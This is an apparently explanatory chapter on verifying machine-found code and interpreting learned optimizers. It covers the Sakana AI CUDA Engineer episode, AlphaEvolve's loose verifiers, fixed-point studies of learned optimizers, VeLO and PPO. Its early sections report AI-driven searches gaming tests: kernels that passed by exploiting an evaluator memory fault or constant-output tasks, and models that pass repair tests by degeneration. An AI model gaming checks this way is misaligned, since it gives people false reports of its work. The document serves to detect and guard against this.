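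## Checking that the code solves the problem and not the test

Explaining why a component scores well is of little use if the score is wrong. A search keeps whatever its evaluator rates highest, so it discards programs that are mistakenly scored too low and keeps those scored too high. Suppose an evaluator gives an undeserved top score to one program in 10,000. A programmer who writes a single program will almost certainly never notice the fault. A search that produces 30,000 programs has a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, and will then return a program with an undeserved score.

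The error also spreads, because searches like FunSearch prompt the language model with high-scoring programs, so a program with a false score becomes an example for later ones. This differs from the meta-overfitting in Lion's search, where the scores were correct but came from tasks that were too small.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a search for faster kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor (GPU). In the system described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard neural network library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The search then evolves faster versions, and each prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest. The 250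 tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark.

Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana AI claimed kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch for common operations. The revised paper gives a far smaller median speedup of 1.52 times for the 186 tasks on which the search at least matched PyTorch. The headline claim therefore rested on a few extreme results, which are the most likely to come from faults in the evaluator.

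After Sakana AI published the kernels, users of X ran them. One reported a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI wrote that the company's code was subtly wrong, and that two benchmark runs with "wildly different results" should have made the team stop and think. A user called main_horse tested the kernels and helped trace the problem to a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to marking one's own homework.

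Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes a common fault that can let a program pass the test without solving the problem. The evaluator runs PyTorch's version to get the right answer, then releases some of the memory with the answer still in it. The candidate program may then receive that same memory when it allocates space for its output. If it writes nothing there, the evaluator still finds the right answer, so a program that does no work passes and runs very fast.

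The company had seen a similar problem before the launch. Halfacree's original article mentions that the company threw out some early results because kernels were reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Apparently the team removed the cases it had caught but did not prevent others.

Within days, Sakana AI conceded that the search had bypassed the correctness check "in a number of cases" and had exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised and promised a revision. The revised paper mentions a small percentage of cases but gives no count. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* cites a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha put the likely gain at 10% to 100%, at most a doubling of speed.

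### Correct kernels with false speed-ups

The measured speed-ups were still unreliable after the memory loophole was closed. In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the search on 200 of the tasks (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times when they excluded tasks they considered contaminated. They list 88 such tasks. If both figures are arithmetic means, the average speed-up on those 88 tasks was about 5.2 times.

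One of the two kernels printed in the paper multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. It runs 51 times as fast as the benchmark's PyTorch code, which treats the diagonal matrix as a full matrix consisting mostly of zeros. The kernel instead multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by one number. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 17 million multiplications, compared with 137 billion multiplications and additions in the PyTorch code. The kernel is correct, but a PyTorch user could get a similar speedup by rewriting one line.

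The other runs 124 times as fast. Its task starts with a three-dimensional convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring points), averages the result over all channels, and applies a softmax, a hyperbolic tangent and a scaling factor. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

After the averaging, each list contains a single number, so its share is always $e^x/e^x = 1$. For any input, the output is tanh(1), about 0.76, times the scaling factor. The kernel contains a long set of loops for the convolution, but it ignores their result and writes this constant. Compilers usually delete calculations whose results are unused, which probably explains the kernel's speed.

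This kernel would pass a complete proof of correctness because it gives the right answer for every ordinary input, so the fault is in the task. The revised February paper still listed diagonal matrices and fused 3D convolutions as examples of gains of 50 times or more, and the September paper shows a kernel of each kind as an example of cheating.

The company's hardened benchmark, robust-kbench, addresses both problems. To find contaminated tasks, the team looked for outputs that all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, barely change with the input, or are uniform along a whole dimension. They also had a language model look for wasteful PyTorch code. Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several starting states and input configurations, and measures running time in more than one way. Its tasks come from realistic networks and include the backward pass, which computes gradients. On this benchmark, the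 best forward kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

Whether a wasteful baseline should disqualify a task is debatable. Scaling Intelligence Lab kept redundant operations that occur in real networks and repaired most other faulty tasks, including those with a softmax after a global average. Removing the waste is a real gain for an engineer whose own code contains it, but that gain is weak evidence of how well the search writes kernels.

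### Why readable code did not prevent the mistake

The February team reports checking its best kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and for trivial or exploitative code. It used the benchmark's tasks unchanged, although the evaluation organisation METR had already filtered out a number of trivial or abnormal ones.

The amount of code was one obstacle, since the published archive contains 30,615 kernels, 17,481 of which had passed as correct. The memory fault was also hard to spot because it involved two programs, the kernel and the evaluator. A kernel's failure to write its output looks like an ordinary bug, and a reader has to know what the evaluator leaves in memory to see why the kernel passed. The softmax kernel is easier to catch because it includes a comment that the softmax of a single value is always 1.0. But the comment comes after all the convolution loops, which look like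 a real implementation.

The outsiders first ran the kernels themselves and got times that did not fit the claims, which gave them a reason to examine particular lines. They could do this in days because the code was public. They could have timed unreadable machine code just as well, so readability helped them most in finding the cause.

### Loose verifiers in mathematics

A mathematical evaluator doesn't measure speed, but it can still be too lenient. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the set-up. They attribute it to evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, and to set-ups that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

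An evaluator that checks a condition only at separate points can accept a function that violates it between them. Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, the score rewards a low average, and the evaluator checks only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere else, with an average of −0.5. A finer grid would not fix the problem, because a wave with a higher frequency could pass in the same way.

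A limit on the slope solves this. Every point lies within 0.05 of a grid point, so if a function's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, its value at any point is at most 0.1 below its value at the nearest grid point. If the evaluator requires a value of at least 0.1 at every grid point, the function can't be negative in between. This test rejects a few valid functions but no longer accepts any invalid ones.

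Georgiev and colleagues stress the design of the verifier. When a score drew the search towards trivial solutions, they looked for one that did not. For constructions meant to work in general, they scored each program on many cases at once, so a trick that worked for one case gained little. They also used checks outside the search, as in their work on Kakeya sets. These are sets of points on a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around, where p is a prime. Such a set must contain a full line in every direction, with as few points as possible. For one three-dimensional construction, which works when p leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, the size is at most

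$$\frac{2p^3 + 7p^2 - 1}{8}$$

Deep Think, another Google system, derived and proved formulas like this one, and the team compared them with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. For p = 5, the formula and a count of the points in the published set both give 53. In one case the team also had a third system, AlphaProof, translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the team checked the proof by hand.

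In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later project with AlphaEvolve, the evaluator automatically rejects malformed outputs, but mathematicians still have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend.

### The checks in order

The component should be rerun in an independent harness written by someone outside the search team, because copying the original evaluation code would also copy its faults. For a GPU kernel, the harness should fill the output memory with invalid numbers before each run and stop timing only when the whole GPU has finished. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports cases in which the work ran on one stream (a queue of GPU tasks) while the evaluator timed another.

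The harness should run the kernel several times on the same input and compare the outputs. Wafer, a start-up, describes a kernel that passed all the company's existing defences and was caught only because its speed looked wrong. The kernel requested more shared memory than the chip allows. It could launch under an older version of AMD's GPU software, but not under a newer one. Wafer was already running each kernel repeatedly to compare times, but discarded the outputs. It has since added a check that the outputs agree.

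An auditor should test the code on new sizes and on inputs that differ in kind as well as in their random numbers, including very large values and strictly positive ones. The auditor should also compare the tolerance with the size of the answers. If every right answer lies within 0.01 of zero and the evaluator accepts errors of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. In the September study, kernels for two simple operations lost part of their advantage on sizes that the search had not used, while those for a more complex block of an image network kept theirs. FunSearch's bin-packing rule c14 similarly failed on unfamiliar lists.

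This step should also cover properties the original test ignored, such as speed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built CUDABEAVER, a benchmark for repairing broken CUDA programs, because models can pass correctness tests by replacing an optimized program with a simpler, slower one. They call this "repair by degeneration".

**Compare the result with a physical limit.** This takes a few lines of arithmetic and can rule out a claim without running anything. Each entry in the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096 multiplications and almost as many additions, so the whole product needs about

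$$2 \times 4096^3 \approx 1.37 \times 10^{11} \text{ operations}$$

At $10^{15}$ operations a second, this takes at least

$$\frac{1.37 \times 10^{11}}{10^{15}} \text{ seconds} \approx 0.14 \text{ milliseconds}$$

Scaling Intelligence Lab works out the same example for Nvidia's H100, which peaks at about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 16-bit numbers. The chip also has to move the two inputs and the output, about 100 million bytes in total, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A kernel can't finish faster than the longer of the computing time and the data-moving time. Here the computing time is longer, and a reported time of 0.05 milliseconds is below it, so something is wrong. Real kernels never use the chip perfectly, so even a time right at the limit is suspicious.

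The limit also caps the possible speed-up. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds for this product, no kernel could be more than about 1.4 times as fast. A 100-fold speed-up would require a baseline that took at least 14 milliseconds, which would be a sign that the baseline was wasteful.

The auditor has to calculate the limit for the task, not for one algorithm. One level of Strassen's method lowers the arithmetic limit by an eighth, to about 0.12 milliseconds, plus the time for some extra additions. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix needs hardly any arithmetic, so its limit with 32-bit numbers is about 0.04 milliseconds, the time needed to read one matrix and write another. A time below the expected limit therefore means either that the kernel skipped necessary work or that the task has a shortcut.

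The last check is to read the lines of code that touch the evaluator. This is slower than the other checks, and it comes last because the auditor can use the earlier results to decide where to look. The important lines allocate and write the output, launch work on the GPU, call library functions or test for particular input sizes. The auditor should also look closely at any constant where one would expect a calculation, and should read the evaluator and the baseline as well as the component.

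| Fault | What exposes it | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Output left over from the reference run | Overwriting the output memory first | A wrong answer |
| Work on a stream that the clock ignores | Timing the whole chip | A longer time |
| Tuning to one input size | New sizes | A smaller speed-up |
| A task whose answer is constant | New inputs | Output that never changes |
| A wasteful baseline | The hardware limit | A baseline far above the limit |
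| CUDA code that the program never calls | Reading | A call to a library function instead |

### What reading adds to the measurements

Readable code lets other people re-examine a result long after the search, even without running it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this with Sakana AI's archive, to get a fair comparison for its own kernels. For each of 59 problems, a review started with the fastest kernel marked correct and rejected any kernel it classified as gaming the test or merely calling PyTorch, moving to the next fastest until it accepted one or ran out.

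A reader can also fix the problems a review finds. Replacing the constant in the softmax kernel with the computed average would restore the missing calculation, and anyone could then measure how fast the kernel runs with that calculation included.

But people reading code find only what they know to look for, and Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it closes the old ones. Language models can read more code than people can, but their judgments aren't yet reliable enough to be conclusive. The September team tuned three of them to detect compilation, memory and numerical errors, using 30 kernels each, and they were right 73% to 82% of the time. The team uses them to decide which kernels to test on a GPU, so a kernel they wrongly approve still has to pass that test.

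A learned optimizer can also exploit a weakness in its training tasks, but no single line of code contains the shortcut, so a reader can't find it and delete it. Independent reruns, new tasks and checks against physical limits can still show that the optimizer's score was misleading. Finding out which shortcut it uses takes experiments on the network itself.

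## Finding out what a learned optimizer does

Such experiments start from the form of the network. The simplest learned optimizers keep a short list of numbers, the hidden state, for each weight of the model they train. At every step, the optimizer takes in that weight's gradient, updates the state and computes the weight's change from it:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, g_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + w^\top h_{t+1}$$

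F is a small recurrent network, so its output at one step is part of its input at the next. The readout $w^\top h$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Every weight in the model uses the same F and $w$ but has its own state.

Ordinary momentum also has this form. Its state is a single number, F is $\beta h + g$, and the readout multiplies by $-\eta$. The value of β tells a reader how quickly a past gradient's influence fades, but a recurrent network has no single weight that sets this. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard design for F, has about 12,700 weights when the state holds 64 numbers. It mixes old and new values in proportions that it recomputes at every step, so the effect of any one weight depends on the current state. Renumbering the 64 entries and reordering the weights to match also produces a different file for exactly the same optimizer.

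### Two tools for studying the network

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, worked out what such networks do without reading their weights. They meta-trained a separate GRU optimizer for each of four problems:

- Linear regression on random data, where the loss is a simple bowl.
- The Rosenbrock function, $(1-x)^2 + 100(y-x^2)^2$, whose minimum lies in a narrow curved valley.
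- A network with 8,577 weights that separates two interlocking crescents of points, known as two moons.
- An image network with 82,250 weights that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It trains on batches of 100 images, so its gradients are noisy.

Meta-training rewarded a low average loss over the whole run. Each learned optimizer beat momentum, Adam and RMSProp (which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients) by that measure, even though the team had picked the settings of all three from 2,500 random candidates. The measure favours a fast start. In linear regression, momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had a lower average loss.

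The first tool is a plot called the update function. The analyst freezes the optimizer's state, feeds in many gradients and plots the resulting change in the weight. The result is a single curve, however many numbers the state contains. For plain gradient descent, it is a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Gradient clipping flattens the ends of the line, momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its steepness.

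The other tool shows how the state moves. The team searched by computer for fixed points, which are states that F leaves unchanged as long as the gradient stays constant. They did this by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, g^*) - h \rVert^2$$

over $h$ for a chosen gradient $g^*$. Close to a fixed point, a matrix can stand in for F. This matrix, the Jacobian, gives the response of every number in the next state to a small change in each number of the current one. Its eigenvectors are directions in which a small displacement keeps its direction and only changes in size, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it changes at each step.

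### An eigenvalue that acts as momentum

An invented optimizer with one number in its state shows how this works:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.9\,h_t + 0.1\,g_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.1\,h_{t+1}$$

The hyperbolic tangent hardly changes small numbers and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. With a gradient of zero, the only fixed point is $h = 0$. The tangent's slope there is 1, so for small values

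$$h_{t+1} \approx 0.9\,h_t + 0.1\,g_t = 0.1\,\big(g_t + 0.9\,g_{t-1} + 0.81\,g_{t-2} + \dots\big)$$

This is momentum, and the eigenvalue 0.9 is its decay factor. If a gradient of 0.1 is followed by zeros, the weight moves by −0.001, then −0.0009, then −0.00081, and so on. These moves add up to −0.01, ten times the first one. Ten steps after the first move, each move is down to 35% of its original size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a memory of about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps.

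The same rule also clips gradients. Starting from $h = 0$, a gradient of 100 would move the weight by −1 under the linear approximation, but the hyperbolic tangent limits the step to −0.1. The rule also lowers its learning rate after a series of large gradients. Under a constant gradient of 5, $h$ settles at about 0.85, where the update function's slope at zero gradient is 58% of what it was at $h = 0$. Nobody wrote clipping or an adaptive learning rate into this rule, and a reader could easily miss both.

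An optimizer whose state has N numbers has N eigenvalues. Near a fixed point, it behaves like N momentum averages running in parallel, each with its own memory and learning rate.

### What the four optimizers do

In the three problems without noise, the optimizer's state always settled at a single fixed point, and one or two eigenvalues accounted for most of its behaviour near that point. Moving the state along the main direction shifted the update function up or down, as momentum does. The MNIST optimizer spread its momentum over several directions.

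The strongest evidence comes from a linear-regression optimizer that performed exactly as well as momentum. Its main eigenvalue and the associated learning rate matched the best settings for momentum, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived mathematically. They then ran only the direction belonging to that eigenvalue, without the rest of the network, and got almost exactly the same behaviour. Longer meta-training produced optimizers that beat momentum, but the team has no equally simple replacement for those.

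**Gradient clipping.** The update functions flatten for large gradients, but the effect of this depends on the problem. In linear regression, most gradients fall on the straight part of the curve. On the Rosenbrock function, a small but noticeable share fall on the flat part. The flattening probably allows a high learning rate inside the valley by limiting the update when a step lands on the steep walls.

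**Learning-rate schedules.** People usually raise the learning rate at the start of training and lower it later. Two of these optimizers, for linear regression and MNIST, follow such a schedule even though they receive only the gradient and have no step counter. Their state starts away from the fixed points and drifts towards them even if every gradient is zero. The drift cancels out in the readout, so it doesn't move the weight. But the update function gets steeper and then flatter as the state drifts, so the learning rate rises and then falls with the number of steps taken.

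**Learning-rate adaptation.** To find this mechanism, the team held the gradient constant at many values and found one fixed point for each. In the three problems without noise, these points form an S-shaped curve. A series of large gradients pulls the state towards an end of the curve, where the update function is flatter, as in the one-number example. RMSProp gets a similar effect by averaging squared gradients instead.

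The lowest learning rates on the curve were close to the best rate for plain momentum. The team suspects that momentum needs a rate low enough to stay stable when a rare large gradient occurs, whereas the learned optimizer can speed up when gradients are small. That would explain part of its advantage.

The MNIST optimizer adapts differently. It has a line of fixed points even when the gradient is zero, and the learning rate varies along that line. The eigenvalue in that direction is about 1, so the state stays where earlier gradients left it. Learning rates in the image network were also lower for biases (constants added to each unit's input) than for other weights, and higher in later layers. Biases had larger gradients in the later layers, which may be how the optimizer separates them, but the team stresses that it found only a correlation.

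### What the method leaves unexplained

Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. They rebuilt only one of the four optimizers, the one that copied momentum, from the mechanisms they had found. The MNIST optimizer's update function produces a smaller step for a very large gradient than for a moderately large one. This happened in several optimizers meta-trained from different random starts, and the team calls its benefit, if there is one, a mystery.

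The linear approximation also holds only near fixed points, while much of the training progress comes early, when the state may be far from any of them. So a reader of the study can predict that the Rosenbrock optimizer will not take a huge step after one bad gradient, but not whether it would train a language model. The researchers hoped that linking mechanisms to properties of the loss would one day answer such questions, but they did not test this.

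### VeLO

Larger learned optimizers are harder to study this way. In VeLO, a recurrent network with 512 units handles each weight tensor (a matrix or list of weights in a layer). It receives statistics of the weights and gradients, the training loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a second, tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, which computes the change to each weight. The tiny network has to run for every weight, so Metz and colleagues put most of the computation in the larger one, which runs only once per tensor. Copies of the larger network for different tensors also share a signal.

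An analyst can still freeze everything except one gradient and plot the update function, but the plot would be valid only for one tensor at one moment, because the larger network keeps changing the smaller one's weights. Fixed points are also hard to analyse because the fraction of training completed keeps changing. Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering VeLO among their open questions, and nobody seems to have published a fixed-point analysis of it since. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) compared the updates of learned optimizers with those of hand-made ones and found clear differences from Adam and similarities with Lion. This comparison describes the optimizers' behaviour but doesn't explain how they compute their updates.

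Metz and colleagues also studied VeLO's behavior by recording its step sizes on three small models. The step sizes rose quickly and then declined gradually, a schedule that no one had programmed. Step sizes for different tensors in the same model could differ by a factor of a million. The loss typically dropped sharply just before the end of the run, so a user who stops a run early or judges it by the loss midway through will underestimate VeLO.

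### Claims and independent tests

Meta-training VeLO used between 1,000 and 4,000 TPU chips for about four weeks. The team reported that on about half of its 83 benchmark tasks, Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss, and on 14% it needed more than 16 times as many. The team also reported that a single run of VeLO beat NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, tuned with 1,000 trials on over 85% of the tasks. However, these tasks resembled the ones used in meta-training.

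The team also published a list of failures. VeLO underperformed on models above roughly 500 million weights. When it was used to train a language model with 8 billion weights, training was unstable and the loss was worse than with an untuned Adafactor at a quarter of the batch size. Performance also declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in meta-training. On one chemistry task, VeLO produced a worse model after 200,000 steps than after 150,000. It also performed poorly on models that were already partly trained, because every run in meta-training had started from random weights.

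In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers with default settings on four workloads from MLCommons, a public benchmark. They disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because a user has to give it the number of training steps in advance and its performance depended heavily on that number. When they gave VeLO the full number of steps that fit into the time limit, it reached the training target on a molecule task but missed the one on an advertising task. With 75% of that number, it missed the molecule target and reached the advertising one.

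With the number of steps fixed, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of the four workloads, the molecule task. On that task, it also had the highest loss of all six optimizers on new data. Meta-training had rewarded only low training loss, which helps explain this result. On a speed score from 0 to 1, VeLO got 0.19 for reaching the training targets in time, while Adam got 1.00. For targets on new data, VeLO scored 0.71 and the best hand-made optimizer scored 0.49. The researchers suspect that being slow helped VeLO there, because several of the workloads overfit and an optimizer that completes fewer steps stops before overfitting sets in.

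The two teams also disagree about which tasks suit VeLO. Metz and colleagues reported that it matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of six MLCommons workloads, all except the molecule task. Differences in how well each team set up Adam may explain much of the disagreement. The Edinburgh test covered four workloads, which are too few to settle how general VeLO is. But its baselines were not tuned for the individual tasks, so VeLO's losses to them are stronger evidence against it.

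### Smaller learned optimizers

Later teams used far less compute for meta-training. *Celo* (2025) describes an optimizer meta-trained in 24 GPU-hours and compares it with 15 hand-made and four learned optimizers on 17 tasks unlike those in its meta-training. *PyLO* (2025) describes a software library that makes VeLO and a smaller learned optimizer available in PyTorch. The library's specialized GPU code cuts their overhead by 86% to 88% compared with a naive version, enough to train a model with a billion weights on a single A100 chip.

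*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reduced meta-training to 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. It leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user, because Celo's learned schedule did not carry over to large models. The learned part is one small network, without VeLO's larger recurrent network. For each weight matrix, this network proposes an update, which Celo2 orthogonalises as Muon does and then divides by its root mean square, a measure of the average size of its entries. The result replaces the sign in Lion's published rule.

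This makes part of the optimizer predictable without any knowledge of the network. Since the result always has a root mean square of 1, the learning rate alone fixes the average size of the step. As with Lion, a weight decay of λ also limits the weights. Once the root mean square of the weight matrix is at most 1/λ, it stays at or below that value, as long as ηλ is below 1. This limit applies to the average over a matrix, not to each weight, and it holds whatever the small network outputs. The network still determines the direction of every step, and nobody has explained how.

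In the team's tests, Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the models in its meta-training, and was competitive with Muon. In an image-task run 25 times longer than any in its meta-training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. The size of the weights changed much as it does under AdamW, and less regularly under VeLO. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for Celo2 and AdamW and kept the best, but ran VeLO once with default settings, so tuning may explain part of Celo2's lead over VeLO.

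Few people seem to use these optimizers for large language models so far. Ranganath sorts optimizers for such models into seven families. One covers discovered rules such as Lion, but none covers optimizers that are themselves neural networks.

### Turning a network into a formula

Symbolic distillation is an attempt to replace the whole network with a formula that has nearly the same outputs. In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022), Zheng, Chen and colleagues did this for several small learned optimizers. In their first example, they took an optimizer meta-trained on image networks for MNIST, used it to train models, and recorded its inputs (the current gradient and the 19 before it) and its output (the weight change).

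A second search then evolves a formula that fits the records, much as Lion's search evolved programs. It builds formulas from operations such as addition, division, powers and hyperbolic functions, and penalises complicated ones. The user gets a range of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate. Fitting the records is easier than searching directly for a formula that works well as an optimizer, because the search can score each candidate against the records without any training runs.

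The team tested the method on rules they already knew. They measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average.

| Known rule | What the regression found | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $-0.01\,g_t$ | The same formula | 1.0 |
| Momentum with decay 0.6 | Weights 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, plus a small extra term | 0.97 |
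| $g_t^2 + g_{t-1} + 2g_{t-2} + e^{g_{t-4}}$ | $0.997\,g_t^2 + 2\tanh(0.47\,g_{t-1} + g_{t-2} - 0.101\,g_{t-9}) + 1.0007 + g_{t-4}$ | 0.98 |
| Adam | A similar fraction with unnecessary extra terms | 0.89 |

Zheng and colleagues say that the regression "faithfully reproduces the known equations", which is too generous. In the third row, it replaced $e^g$ with 1 + g. The two are nearly equal for small gradients, but for a gradient of 2 they give 7.4 and 3. A high R² therefore shows only that a formula fits the gradients in the records, few of which are large.

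### Reading the distilled formula

For the learned optimizer, one of the resulting formulas was

$$\Delta\theta_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{arcsinh}(t)}\left(\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\right)$$

where the $c_i$ are 20 fitted constants. The function erfc minus 1 is an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to −1. The team points out a step size that shrinks with time, a sum over past gradients that resembles momentum, and several functions that limit large values. These are mostly the mechanisms that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found with fixed points.

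A hand calculation also shows how far the formula can move the weights. If $t$ is the step number, the factor in front is 0.013 at the start, about 0.001 after ten steps and 0.00016 after a hundred. The bracket never exceeds 1 in size, so each weight can move by at most about 0.1 in the first 1,000 steps and by less than 0.2 in the first 10,000. The formula will therefore fail on any long run in which the weights have to move further.

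The bracketed expression also reaches its limits quickly. The team rescaled the inputs to a standard deviation of 1, and a gradient of that size, with no history, already brings the expression to 90% of its maximum. The formula therefore comes close to taking the sign of a mixture of current and past gradients, as Lion does.

An extreme batch is a good test of the formula. The tangent limits the influence of each past gradient, but the hyperbolic sine magnifies the current one, turning 5 into 74. According to the formula, one faulty batch can reverse the direction in which a weight is moving, whatever the past gradients were, unless the $c_i$ are very large. An auditor can feed the network the same sequence of gradients and check whether the weight also reverses. If it doesn't, the formula is wrong about extreme inputs, which matter most for safety.

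A formula also lets people compare optimizers. Zheng and colleagues computed the average age of the past gradients an optimizer uses, weighting each gradient by the size of its coefficient. The average was nine steps for momentum with a decay of 0.9, about 25 for one learned optimizer and only about five for another. Within each design, the optimizer with improved meta-training used older gradients on average and made faster progress, but two pairs of optimizers are weak evidence for a general rule.

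### Does the formula match the network?

The best learned optimizer in the study also takes in quantities computed as in Adam. Its distilled formula is a weighted sum of recent inputs, each softly clipped with a hyperbolic tangent. The formula has an R² of 0.88, which leaves 12% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about a third of the typical variation in the updates ($\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$). Random errors of this size may cancel out over thousands of steps, but even a small error accumulates if it always points the same way.

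Zheng and colleagues therefore also used the formulas to train a slightly larger network than the one in meta-training. Most formulas did almost as well as their optimizer networks, but none did better. The best optimizer reached a loss of 0.08 as a network and 0.09 as a formula. For three others, the formula's loss was higher by 0.01 or 0.02, well within the spread between runs. For another, the loss rose from 0.19 to 0.33.

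For the paper's more impressive result, the team kept the form of the best formula and retrained its constants on ResNet-50, an image network with 23.5 million weights. The retraining used less than 30 gigabytes of GPU memory. The retrained formula then reached 95.40% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, against 95.31% for the best of 12 settings of gradient descent with momentum, a difference of nine of the 10,000 test images. The original networks need too much memory to run at this scale, so the team did not test them, and nobody knows whether the formula would have beaten them.

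An auditor can examine the retrained formula as an optimizer, but it no longer describes the network because its constants come from different training. Someone who still uses the network has to rely on the original formula, with its R² of 0.88, to understand it. VeLO has no such formula, and getting one would probably be much harder, since symbolic distillation failed in a later comparison when the network had many inputs. Learned rules for reinforcement learning also have several inputs, and people have had to describe them in other ways.

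## Turning a learned reinforcement-learning rule into something people can state

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An update rule uses a stretch of experience to define a loss, which determines which actions should become more likely and by how much. An optimizer such as Adam then uses the loss to change the agent's weights. A machine search for better update rules often produces a neural network. People have turned one such network into a two-line formula, but they have only described parts of the behaviour of a later, much larger one.

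### What PPO limits

Most hand-made rules use a value function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a state under its current policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. The advantage of an action, $A$, is the total the agent can expect after taking that action, minus the value of the state. If a state has a value of 10 and the expected total after an action is 12, that action has an advantage of +2.

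The agent should take actions with a positive advantage more often. But it estimates advantages from a limited sample, and they apply only to the policy that collected the sample, so large changes make training unstable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used rule designed by hand, therefore limits the change. It measures the change with $r$, an action's new probability divided by its old one, so an action going from 10% to 15% has an $r$ of 1.5. PPO gives the agent an incentive to raise $r$ for an action with a positive advantage only up to 1 + ε, and to lower it for one with a negative advantage only down to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, these limits are 1.2 and 0.8.

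### The drift function

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, kept the advantages and searched only for a better limit. They used a theory called Mirror Learning, in which the agent maximises the average, over its recorded actions, of

$$r A - f(r, A)$$

The first term favours good actions. The second is a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and its average over the actions in a state is the drift function. PPO fits this form, as do many other existing rules, according to *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024). PPO's penalty is

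$$f_{\text{PPO}}(r, A) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(r - \mathrm{clip}(r, 1 \pm \epsilon)\big)\,A\Big)$$

where clip moves $r$ to the nearer limit if it lies outside, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For $A = 1$ and $r = 1.5$ the penalty is 0.3, which leaves a score of 1.2, exactly what the agent would get at $r = 1.2$.

The theory sets three conditions:

1. The drift is never negative.
2. It is zero if the policy stays the same ($r = 1$).
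3. Its slope is also zero at that point.

Under these conditions, no update makes the policy worse, and the policy's return converges to the best possible. The first claim follows from comparing the old and new policies' scores in any state. The old policy scores zero, because its own advantages average to zero and it has no drift. The new policy has the highest score, so it scores at least zero. Its average advantage is therefore at least as large as its drift, which can't be negative. A policy with a non-negative average advantage in every state earns at least as much as the old one.

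The third condition keeps the agent from getting stuck. The penalty $10\,|r-1|$ meets the first two conditions, but if the advantage is 1, raising $r$ by 0.1 gains only 0.1 and adds a penalty of 1, so the agent would never change its policy. If the penalty is flat at $r=1$, small steps towards better actions add almost no penalty.

The proof assumes exact advantages and an agent that finds the best-scoring policy. Real agents estimate the advantages and take a few gradient steps, so the guarantee applies to an ideal version of the rule.

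### Evolving a replacement

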